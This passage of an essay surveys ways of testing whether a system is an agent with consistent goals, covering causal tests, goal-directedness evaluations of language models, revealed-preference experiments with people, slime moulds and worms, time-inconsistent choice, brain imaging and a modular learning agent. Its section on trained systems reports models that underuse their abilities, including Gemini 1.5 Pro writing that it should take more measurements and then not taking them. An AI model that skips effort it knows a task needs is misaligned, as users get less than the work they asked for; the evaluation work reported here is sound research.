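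Kenton and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their test to the one in *Agents and Devices*. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, every description of them is already short, so a goal can't make it much shorter. And because Orseau and colleagues use only what a system actually does, they might mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The first objection is sound. The second is weaker, because the device description "it stays where it is" also predicts the rock perfectly. But the two tests do differ when a device and an agent have behaved identically so far and have equally simple descriptions. No calculation on past behaviour can then tell them apart, but a new experiment might.

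The causal test's result also depends on which variables the observer includes in the model. If we leave out what a system values, the test identifies a cause of that thing as the goal instead. For example, if our model of Nora includes her bank balance but not her car, she will appear to want the money for its own sake. If we leave out a decision, the test identifies whatever the decision directly affects as the decision. Kenton and colleagues say that a choice of variables is in a sense a frame for modelling the system, and Abel and colleagues later argued that agency in general depends on a frame.

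The test's result also depends on how detailed the model is. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a learning system has a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which takes the action the critic rates highest. In a detailed model, the test finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high rating and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction, so neither directly aims at the reward. In a coarser model that leaves out the ratings, the test finds one agent that aims at the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. This suggests that we may be able to describe Nora both as one agent and as several, as long as we say which level of detail we mean. The test also mistakenly counts a person and a robot with the same goal as a single agent, so it couldn't separate two parts of Nora that wanted the same thing.

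MacDermott and colleagues criticise the test because the observer has to label some variables as mechanisms, which set how other variables behave. One example is the probability that the mouse slips. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the test detects an agent only when they are included. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that their own score may change with circumstances, and suggest that changing a system's environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to predict its behaviour in a single setting.

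In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn the causal definition into a scale. They rank systems by how they generate actions, how well they represent the effects of those actions, and how they adapt. Thermostats rank lowest because they don't adapt. Language models adapt to the current conversation, and people can also revise how they learn. Miehling and colleagues based this ranking on their own judgement, not on results from running the test.

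### Measurements on trained systems

Researchers have recently measured the goal-directedness of language models. A system may fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use the abilities it has, and a score based only on success mixes the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal:

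goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three, four or five. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues separately test how well a model measures by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the full task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model that used its full measuring ability would average 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

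The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness, on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a lasting property of a model. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

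These scores cover only the goal stated in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that perfectly balanced accuracy against speed would score below 1 for accuracy alone. The method also assumes that a model uses its abilities more fully in short tasks than in long ones. The results fit this assumption, but other systems might work harder on long tasks.

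Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the internals of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as well as its behaviour. The model could see the whole of a grid with walls and had to find its way to a goal square. It made the best move 97% of the time in 7-by-7 grids but only 79% of the time in 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

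Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some grids. The model reached the goal in 99% of these runs but picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. If so, a description with one goal and random errors would miss a pattern in the errors. Adding a second goal to the description might capture the pattern, but so might adding a simple reaction to keys, and the researchers didn't compare the two.

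To find out whether the remaining mistakes came from false beliefs, they trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, especially the walls, but on average 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This supports the idea that the model often pursued its goal sensibly with a poor picture of where things were, which nobody could have inferred from its moves alone.

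The evidence has two weaknesses. Some of these moves would match by chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one can be best. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, perhaps because the researchers reduced each blurry map to a single most likely location for the model and the goal. When they allowed for several likely locations, the maps accounted for more of the moves, though this also makes a match easier. In preliminary experiments, they altered the model's internal activity one layer at a time, at the kind of position where they had read the maps, and its moves didn't change. They had found information about the grid inside the model, but hadn't shown that the model used it there to decide where to go.

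## Choice experiments with people and animals

An observer who may propose any goal can find one that fits whatever a system does. Economists avoid this by restricting what the goal can be about. They give a person a budget to spend on two goods at known prices, then repeat this with other budgets and prices. They then check whether all the purchases fit a utility function that depends only on how much of each good the person gets and treats more as always better. Many sets of purchases fit no such function, so a person can fail the test.

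### The budget test

Suppose Nora spends exactly $10 a week at a café that sells only coffee and muffins. In the second week the café swaps the two prices.

| | Coffee | Muffin | Nora buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 muffins | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 muffins | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 Nora could have bought the second week's basket and had $2 left for another coffee. She didn't, so economists say she revealed a preference for the first basket. In week 2 she revealed the opposite preference in the same way. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

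The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a person's purchases reveal, directly or through a chain of other purchases, that basket A is at least as good as basket B, then A must cost at least as much as B at the prices where the person bought B. Anyone who maximises a continuous, increasing utility function obeys this rule. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967, showing that if a finite set of purchases obeys the rule, some such function fits them all. Researchers therefore don't have to guess the function's shape beforehand.

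A person either obeys the rule or doesn't, so Afriat later proposed an efficiency index that measures how far the choices fall short. We multiply every budget by the same fraction when we compare baskets. At 90%, Nora's $10 counts as $9, which is still more than the $8 price of the other week's basket, so the contradiction remains. At 80%, it counts as $8, just enough to buy the other basket. The two baskets can then be equally good, which removes the contradiction. Her index is 0.8, the largest fraction that removes the violation. This means that each week she could have spent 20% less on a basket that, judging by her choice in the other week, was at least as good.

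A trader could buy each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sell it to Nora in the week when she pays $10 for it, making $4 on her $20 of spending. In 2011, Echenique, Lee and Shum based a rival index on this version of the money pump.

### How easily chance passes

Two weeks at the café make a very weak test. Nora contradicts herself only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on coffee when coffee is expensive, and more than two thirds on muffins when muffins are expensive. If she divided her money at random, each would happen one time in three and both would happen one time in nine, so she would pass eight times out of nine. If the café had changed both prices by the same percentage, she could not have failed, because she could have afforded every basket at the lower prices that she could afford at the higher ones.

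A useful test needs many budgets that cross, meaning that each of two budgets allows baskets the other doesn't. Researchers check whether they have enough by simulating people who choose at random and counting how many pass.

### Twenty-five budgets and 1,182 people

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large experiment. The researchers tested 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that varied randomly from round to round. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen round, at one euro for every four points.

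Choi and colleagues report an average index of 0.881. They found that 22.8% of participants had no violations and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian suggested. Simulated random choosers averaged 0.659, and all had violations. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. So random choice doesn't explain the participants' consistency, though more than three quarters of them made choices that no utility function over the two accounts fits exactly.

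Scoring higher than random choosers is still a modest achievement. Someone who puts every point in the blue account scores a perfect 1, because the choices fit a utility function that counts only blue points. But the two accounts have equal chances, so whenever blue points cost more than red ones, this person could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every decision, with the colours swapped, and recalculated the index, which fell to an average of 0.733. They also point out that obeying the axiom doesn't imply obeying Savage's axioms, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a participant maximises expected utility.

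The index also depends on the worst violation, so one careless click can lower a participant's score more than a long series of small contradictions. It has no natural threshold for a good enough score. Houtman and Maks's measure is instead the size of the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other, which averaged 22.4 of the 25. By that count, removing a few choices would leave most participants with choices that fit a utility function, but the count gives trivial and expensive mistakes the same weight.

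We can't tell from a low score what went wrong. Choi and colleagues list mistakes in calculating or using the mouse, simple rules that people use to save effort, and hidden factors that change what someone wants from one round to the next. Such factors would affect Nora's score if we mixed her payday and Saturday choices. Scores also vary with the people and the setting. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same task, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though their 50 budgets gave them more chances to contradict themselves.

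In a sample of 517 households, Choi and colleagues found that when the person who mainly handled the finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth on average, depending on the analysis. These estimates allow for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding income from earlier years, for the 449 households with the data, hardly changed the result. They conclude that the experiment measures an ability that also affects decisions elsewhere in life.

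This is decent evidence that the index measures something lasting, but the researchers didn't assign anyone a level of consistency, so it can't show that consistency made people richer. People who take care with tedious online tasks, for example, might do better both in the experiment and with household accounts. The association was significant at the 5% level with the Houtman–Maks measure, but only at the 10% level with one of Varian's, which also adjusts budgets to remove violations.

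### Cycles and changing tastes

Another kind of experiment offers the same few options again and again and looks for cycles, the pattern that lets a money pump work. The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the most influential one in 1969, using five gambles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, repeated it with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
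|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| D | 10 in 24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so a person might ignore the difference and take the larger prize. That person would choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The difference in chances between A and E is obvious, so the same person might choose E over A, which completes a cycle.

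Tversky started with 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cyclical preferences. Each compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. People often gave different answers to the same question, so Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this standard, some participants had cyclical preferences.

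Regenwetter and colleagues object to using majority choices to test whether a person's preferences are cyclical. In the earlier example, the votes of Nora's parts formed a cycle because the parts had three different rankings of the speaker, watch and headphones. Suppose instead that Nora herself has each of those rankings on a third of days. Over many days she makes each choice in the cycle two thirds of the time, so her majority choices are cyclical even though her ranking on any given day is not.

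They therefore tested a different hypothesis: at each choice, a person has some complete ranking without ties, but the ranking may differ from one choice to the next. This rules out a good deal. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, both preferences must be present at least 80% of the time, and so must a preference for A over C. A person who chose A over C only 70% of the time would refute the hypothesis, even though their majority choices look perfectly transitive. In general, where P is the probability of a choice:

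P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For five gambles, the 20 inequalities of this form are a complete test of the hypothesis.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data, six of his eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one of the six did so by too much to put down to chance. For their own experiment, they recruited 18 students without screening them and used Tversky's gambles, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third that offered gift certificates for things like coffee and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices. Of the 54 sets of results, 36 satisfied every inequality and only two, both from the same student, broke any of them significantly. Chance alone could produce that many at a 5% threshold.

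The test could have detected many other patterns. In simulations with 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that break the inequalities, it rejected the hypothesis 76.6% of the time. But that figure is an average over those patterns, so the test may be worse at detecting the cycles that Tversky had in mind.

The dispute continues. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, apply a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time to six replications of Tversky's task. The model fits most individuals well, and many of them have cycles in their majority choices that it predicts. Regenwetter and colleagues could reply that a person whose rankings change can produce the same majorities. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that they assume a person picks a ranking at random for each choice. If a ranking instead lasts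 for a morning, that morning's answers depend on each other, and calculations that treat them as independent may be wrong.

The experiments also can't test whether people have incomplete preferences. Participants had to pick one gamble from each pair, so someone who couldn't rank two gambles gave the same kind of answer as someone who could. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they have no preference.

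Even if changing rankings explain all the data, they count against the claim that a person has one utility function. Under this hypothesis, a person can use any of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles, in any proportions. Each momentary ranking is free of cycles, but the person lacks the single fixed ranking that an ideal agent has. One could keep the fixed ranking and attribute the variation to errors, but when someone splits their choices between two gambles almost evenly, the error rate has to approach 50%. One earlier study that assumed no real cycles had to allow for error rates above 25%.

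### A slime mould and a third food

Researchers can study animals and simpler organisms to ask whether consistent choice needs a brain. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that creeps towards food. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on it, the slime mould reliably picks the better of two options that differ in one respect, such as food concentration. It can make most of these choices simply by moving towards or away from a stimulus.

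The slime mould can also learn from samples. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave it a version of the two-armed bandit, a problem in which a chooser must sample two options repeatedly to find out which gives more reward. They found that it compares the options and combines information from many samples.

In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds foods that differed both in quality and in how brightly they were lit. Slime moulds avoid light, so a richer food under a lamp may be no more attractive than a poorer one in the dark. When the slime moulds were offered two foods at a time, their preferences formed no cycles. But their preference between two foods changed when the experimenters added a third that was worse than either.

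This breaks a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a utility function assigns a number to each food, adding a third food doesn't change the first two numbers, so it shouldn't change which of those two is preferred. As *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes, people often make the same switch, which an experiment that offered only pairs would not detect. Colonies of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants avoid it in some situations, so a group of animals can be more consistent in this respect than a single cell.

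We could still give the slime mould a utility function that depends on all the foods on offer, so that "this food when a worse one is nearby" counts as a different outcome from "this food alone". But if every set of foods has its own outcomes, we can no longer use the function to predict what the slime mould will choose from a new set.

### Worms that pass the budget test

The nematode *C. elegans* is a microscopic worm with 302 neurons. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, found a way to give it budgets. They used two kinds of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster. A worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, which takes effort. Each contraction draws in about the same volume of liquid, so if the bacteria are twice as dense, the worm needs half as many contractions to eat the same amount. Contractions therefore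 work like money, and diluting a food raises its price.

The researchers clamped each worm by its middle in a small channel where streams of the two foods flowed side by side. The worm could move its head freely between the streams, but each contraction in one meant forgoing one in the other. Electrodes counted the contractions for 12 minutes. Katzen and colleagues tested seven combinations of food densities, with between six and 28 worms at each, and ran the whole experiment both with worms that had previously eaten the two foods and with worms that hadn't.

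Both groups preferred the better food at equal densities, but made most of their contractions on the other food when the better one was dilute enough. Neither group's average choices at the seven combinations violated the axiom. A formula that economists often use for human consumers also fitted these averages well.

Two features of the design weaken this result. Each worm faced only one combination, so no worm could contradict itself, and the result concerns averages across different worms. The test was also easy, since random choosers would pass it 87% of the time with the seven budgets used. Katzen and colleagues therefore used their data to predict what worms would choose from a standard set of 11 budgets, which random choosers pass only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed in at least 98% of simulations, which is encouraging, but no worm has been tested on those budgets.

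Katzen and colleagues' explanation of the result is more informative than the result itself. Worms spent a larger share of their contractions on a food as it became relatively cheaper. The researchers prove that with two goods, any chooser whose spending follows this pattern passes the test, whatever the budgets. Nora failed the test at the café because she did the reverse, spending 80% of her money on coffee when it was expensive and 20% when it was cheap.

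A worm can follow the pattern without comparing baskets. It swallowed at about the same rate in both streams, so its choice depended on how long its head stayed in each. Katzen and colleagues suggest that sensory neurons lengthen or shorten each swing of the head according to the food it meets. One such neuron they recorded responded when the food got worse, but its activity didn't track the utility of what the worm ate. Another experiment, in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, points to a similarly simple mechanism. Worms undervalue food that is hard to eat, much as economic models predict, plausibly because they leave patches of it at a different rate.

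We also don't know what the worms are maximising, if anything. Katzen and colleagues rule out the total amount of food, the amount of the better food, and a simple estimate of growth, because a worm maximising any of these would have stayed in one stream as much as it could, and the worms ate some of both foods. They may benefit from a mixed diet, be checking whether the other stream has improved, or be unable to stop swinging their heads in time.

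An even simpler system can get a perfect score. Suppose a machine at the café just divides any budget by two, spending half on coffee and half on muffins. Its choices always maximise the number of coffees multiplied by the number of muffins, so it has an index of 1 on every possible set of budgets. Katzen and colleagues accept that this kind of consistency neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning.

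So worms passed a version of a test that more than three quarters of the Dutch participants failed. The comparison is unfair to the people, because each of them faced 25 budgets alone, while the worms faced seven between them and had their individual differences averaged out. Even if the tests had been identical, it would be a mistake to rank the two species by their scores. The test shows only whether a permitted utility function summarises the choices, not whether the chooser has beliefs or makes plans. Many of the people who failed could presumably have said what they wanted from the experiment and planned how to spend the money.

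An experimenter could learn more about the worm by changing what its actions do, as in the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. For example, swallowing in one stream could deliver food from the other. A worm that only reacts to what its head touches would keep returning to the stream that tastes better, even if it always got the worse food there.

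## Whether one person behaves as several agents

The budget test doesn't account for when a person makes each choice, but Nora's inconsistency depends predictably on timing. She prefers to save while Saturday is days away, and prefers the phone once she is in the shop. Many people's rankings seem to change like this as a reward gets closer, and some researchers take this change as evidence that a person is a cluster of agents.

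### How waiting can reverse a choice

Suppose Nora values a sum of money at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days).

| Choice | Value of the 50 | Value of the 80 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 now or 80 tomorrow | 50 ÷ 1 = 50 | 80 ÷ 2 = 40 | 50 |
| 50 in ten days or 80 in eleven | 50 ÷ 11 = 4.5 | 80 ÷ 12 = 6.7 | 80 |

If she still follows this formula ten days later, the second choice will have turned into the first, and she will take the 50 after all. She changes her mind about 16 hours before the 50 is due.

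Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. Under exponential discounting, each day of waiting removes the same percentage of a reward's value. At 30% a day, a reward of 80 tomorrow is worth 56 today, which is more than a reward of 50 today. Adding ten days to both delays multiplies both values by the same number, so the ranking never changes.

With hyperbolic discounting, today's Nora wants her future self to wait for the 80, and that future self wants the 50. Payday Nora and Saturday Nora have the same conflict. But the table records only what Nora prefers today, and most experiments also ask both questions on the same day, so a person who gives both answers hasn't yet changed her mind.

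Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, checked whether people who give such answers later change their minds. First-year economics students in Vancouver chose between $100 and a sum of $99 to $110 a week later, and made similar choices with amounts a tenth as large. The earlier payment was immediate in some choices and four or five weeks away in others. After those four or five weeks, the students chose again between payment that day and payment a week later.

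More than half of the 176 students whose answers Halevy analysed kept to their earlier choices. But a quarter of these consistent students had treated immediate and distant payments differently on the first day, and about half of those who changed their minds had treated them alike. So comparing students' first-day answers was a poor way to predict who would later change their minds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some appeal in the principle that people shouldn't disagree with their future selves, but none in the principle that only the time between two rewards should matter.

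### Explanations with a single agent

A single agent could also give the answers in the table if she doubted that she would be paid. Suppose the person who owes Nora the money has a constant daily risk of disappearing, but she doesn't know how large the risk is. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that, for one simple set of beliefs about the risk, her chance of still getting the money after *t* days is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*). The values in the table are then ordinary expected values.

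This Nora would act differently when the ten days were over. If the payer was still around, she would conclude that the risk was probably low and give the 80 an 11 in 12 chance of arriving the next day. Its expected value would be about 73, so she would wait, as planned. Halevy tried to keep such doubts small by paying students in classes they had to attend anyway. He suggests that doubt about future payment and unexpected needs for cash explain some of his results, but after he allowed for both, a substantial gap remained between students' first-day answers and their later behaviour.

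People's circumstances also change while they wait. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week in advance, and about half chose a healthy one. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, only about 20% chose a healthy snack. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) shows that a single consistent agent could produce the same kind of switch, so it need not be evidence of a separate, greedier later self.

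Suppose there is a 20% chance that a person will feel overfull next week, in which case the unhealthy snack will be worth 5 less to them than the healthy one, and otherwise it will be worth 1 more. On average it is worth 0.2 less (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5), so they choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, 80% of such people will switch to the unhealthy one, though they wanted the same things all along and only learned whether they felt overfull. Adding enough people who always prefer the unhealthy snack would lower the share who plan to eat healthily to the half that Read and van Leeuwen observed.

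This seems unlikely to be why most people abandon healthy snacks, but their choices alone don't rule it out. Strack and Taubinsky consider options that lie along one scale, with a single favourite for each person, as in Black's voting result. They prove that the choices then rule out a single consistent agent only if people who prefer A to B in advance always prefer B to A later. Experimenters rarely see such complete reversals.

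Measuring the strength of the bias is just as hard. In another example from Strack and Taubinsky, someone plans to divide a task equally between two days, but on average does only 45% of it on the first day. Economists often describe such behaviour with a number that is 1 for someone with no bias and lower for someone who gives extra weight to the present. Strack and Taubinsky got estimates from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what they assumed the person learned before starting work, and every estimate fitted the data exactly. Experimenters can estimate the bias better if they measure the options against something whose value to the person won't change in the meantime, such as money paid in the distant future.

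### Binding a later self

Economists also look for people who, like payday Nora with her locked account, choose to restrict their own future options.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) report the best-known field experiment of this kind, which they ran with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them an account that locked their money away until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one and had no financial advantage over it. Of the 710 clients, 202 opened an account, and most of those also paid a small fee for a savings box that only the bank could unlock.

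Before making the offer, the researchers asked clients to choose between 200 pesos immediately and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same two sums in six and seven months. About 27.5% were more patient in the second choice, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, but 19.8% were less patient. Ashraf and colleagues think the reversals in the less patient group were mostly noise. If noise produces both kinds of reversal equally often, it also explains most of the 27.5%, and only about 8% of clients had a real bias towards the present.

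The answers do seem to contain some information. Women who were more patient about the distant choice than about the near one were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, a result significant at the 10% level. The difference for men was under 5 points and could easily be due to chance. Reversals in the other direction didn't predict who would open an account.

After a year, the average balance in the group assigned to receive the offer, including people who turned it down, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group. This difference was about 80% of the offer group's average starting balance, but it was significant only at the 10% level. A third group had received a similar visit from the bank's marketers, who encouraged them to save but didn't offer the new account. The offer group's average balance grew by 288 pesos more than this group's, which could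 be due to chance. But clients in the offer group were 5.6 percentage points more likely than those in the marketing group to have increased their savings at all, a difference significant at the 5% level. The lock therefore seems to have helped some people save, but its average effect is uncertain.

Half of the accounts still held only the 100 pesos needed to open them. Some of these clients may have opened an account just to please the marketer who had come to their home. Others seem to have valued the lock. When 110 accounts reached their chosen date, clients kept their savings in 109 of them.

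The clients may also have been protecting their money from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. A woman who locks up money to keep it from her husband may have no conflict with her future self. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account, but they note that single women may also want to keep money from relatives.

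### What weak demand for commitment means

Most clients in the Philippines turned the account down, and David Laibson, an economist who developed a standard model of bias towards the present, has noted that people elsewhere seldom pay for such commitments. People who decline may still have a conflict with their later selves. They may not foresee it, or may foresee it and still want access to their money.

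For example, payday Nora paid for the lock because it was worth 3.5 to her after the fee, compared with 3 for an open account. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an emergency in which having her money locked up would make her worse off by 6. The lock's value falls by 0.6 to 2.9, so she leaves the account open, even though she predicts exactly what she will do on Saturday.

People who do accept commitments may still predict their own behaviour badly. In a later experiment in the Philippines, 27% of people accepted an account with regular instalments and 42% accepted one that restricted withdrawals, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary, *When Commitment Fails*. Those who chose instalments also set their own penalty for missing them. The research paper of the same title reports that 55% of them defaulted, probably because many had set the penalty too low. It suggests that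 they were only partly aware of their lack of self-control. If Nora's payday self is playing a game against her Saturday self, it may predict her Saturday self's choices badly.

Commitment shows that a person expects to act against her present wishes and wants to prevent it. But Nora would also put her alarm clock across the room to stop herself from going back to sleep, and we needn't treat her sleepiness as an agent with beliefs and goals. A later self that found new ways around the restrictions would be better evidence of a second agent.

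A client with a Philippine account who had locked her savings until they reached a certain amount could have got around the lock by borrowing the remainder for five minutes, depositing it, and withdrawing everything. Ashraf and colleagues had no evidence that anyone did. This is weak evidence because there were only 62 accounts of this type, but it fits a later self that gives in to nearby temptations better than one that plans how to get the money.

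A person's several selves need not conflict. Cosaert and Potoms, in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, model a person who enjoys anticipating and remembering purchases as well as making them. The model includes an internal form of commitment that keeps the person consistent over time. They found that anticipation was important for explaining Spanish households' purchases, but time inconsistency was not strictly necessary.

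### One value signal or two

If separate selves make Nora's immediate and delayed choices, brain scans might show separate systems at work. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people while they chose between a smaller gift certificate sooner and a larger one later. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes this as the first brain-imaging study of choices over time. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve cell activity.

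McClure and colleagues found that several brain regions associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when a certificate was available that day. Regions of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active during every choice. When a certificate was available that day, the prefrontal and parietal regions were more active relative to the reward regions if the person chose to wait than if they took it. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system responds especially to immediate rewards while another evaluates rewards at any delay.

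But an immediate reward is usually also worth more to the person choosing. By Nora's formula, 50 now is worth 11 times as much as 50 in ten days, so a single system that tracked value would also respond more strongly to the immediate payment. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could compare 50 now with 550 in ten days, since both are worth 50 to her. A single value system should respond equally to both, whereas a system devoted to immediate rewards should respond more to the immediate 50.

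In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher separated value from immediacy in a different way. They used each person's choices to work out how much that person valued delayed money. During the scans, people chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum up to six months later. Because the $20 stayed the same, changes in activity from one choice to the next had to come from the delayed sum. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value the person placed on that sum, which shouldn't happen in a system that responds only to immediate rewards. The main weakness is the small sample, which was ten people according to *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation*.

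Later results mostly support a shared value signal that other parts of the brain influence. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, adolescents had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, when they chose a larger, later reward than when they chose a smaller, earlier one. We would expect the opposite if this region simply pushed people towards immediate rewards. The researchers suggest that the later rewards were worth more to the adolescents who chose them.

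Ye and Wang (2023), in *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network*, looked at patterns of activity across brain regions rather than at each region alone. The patterns that distinguished people's choices involved regions associated with self-control as well as regions associated with value, but these patterns didn't necessarily cause the choices.

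Stimulating the brain gives better evidence about causes. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* applied magnetic stimulation to a region near the back of the brain and measured its effect on people's choices. It concluded that the region helps people wait by focusing their attention on their own future, and investigated whether the region does this by changing value signals elsewhere. This is evidence of a division of labour, not of two systems that want different things. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* describes a similar model with five brain systems, which represent the options, recall relevant memories, calculate values, compare them, and produce a movement.

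The dispute is unresolved. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* found no agreement on what each brain region contributes to choices over time, and *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* later treated both competing systems and a single value system as possible explanations.

Even if we had a clear answer about value signals, we wouldn't know how many agents Nora contains. A single signal could be the sum of several members' utilities, like the group utility in Harsanyi's theorem. Separate systems could also serve one goal, as her eyes and hands do when she picks up a cup. To identify a brain system as an agent, we would need it to pass something like the causal test of Kenton and colleagues.

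### A learner built from several selves

Computer simulations avoid this problem because the researchers choose the parts and their goals. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues built a learner from four parts to test whether such a design has advantages (*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, 2022).

Their learner moves around a grid with four resources, which we can think of as food, water, warmth and salt, each most plentiful in a different place. It has an internal level for each resource, which rises when the learner finds some and falls slowly with every step. All four levels start at 0.5, and the target for each is 5. The learner sees only the squares around it, so it has to discover where the resources are and then move between them.

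The unitary version is one neural network, whose reward is the reduction in a combined measure of all four shortages or excesses. The modular version has four networks, each with a reward that depends on one need. Each network scores every possible move, and the learner adds the scores and takes the move with the highest total. If the food network gives 5 to north and 4 to east, and the water network gives 1 to north and 4 to east, the totals are 6 and 8, so based on these two networks alone the learner would go east. The four networks together had about as many adjustable connections as the single one. For the weight on future rewards, Dulberg and colleagues gave both versions the value that worked best for the unitary version.

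The modular learner's biggest advantage was in exploration. Learners like these usually start by making many random moves, which become rarer as they learn. The unitary learner did better when this random phase was longer, up to 10,000 steps. The modular learner matched or outperformed the best unitary learners with only 1% of its moves random from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when hunger leads the learner to food, the water network is also exposed to a new part of the grid.

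In a second test, one internal level was fixed at 20 halfway through each run, far above its target and any value the learner had encountered before. Across 50 runs, the unitary learner lost control of its other three needs and didn't clearly recover, while the modular learner kept them stable.

The unitary learner's reward formula may explain part of this failure. It takes the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four gaps between level and target. If every gap is 1, closing one of them brings a reward of about 0.27. Once the fixed level is 15 above its target, closing one of the other gaps brings only 0.002, because the large gap dominates the total. In the modular learner, a network gets a reward of 1 for closing the same gap. A unitary learner that added the squares of the gaps would also get 1, however far the fixed level was from its target. The test therefore doesn't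 show whether the failure came from having a single goal or from the formula used for it.

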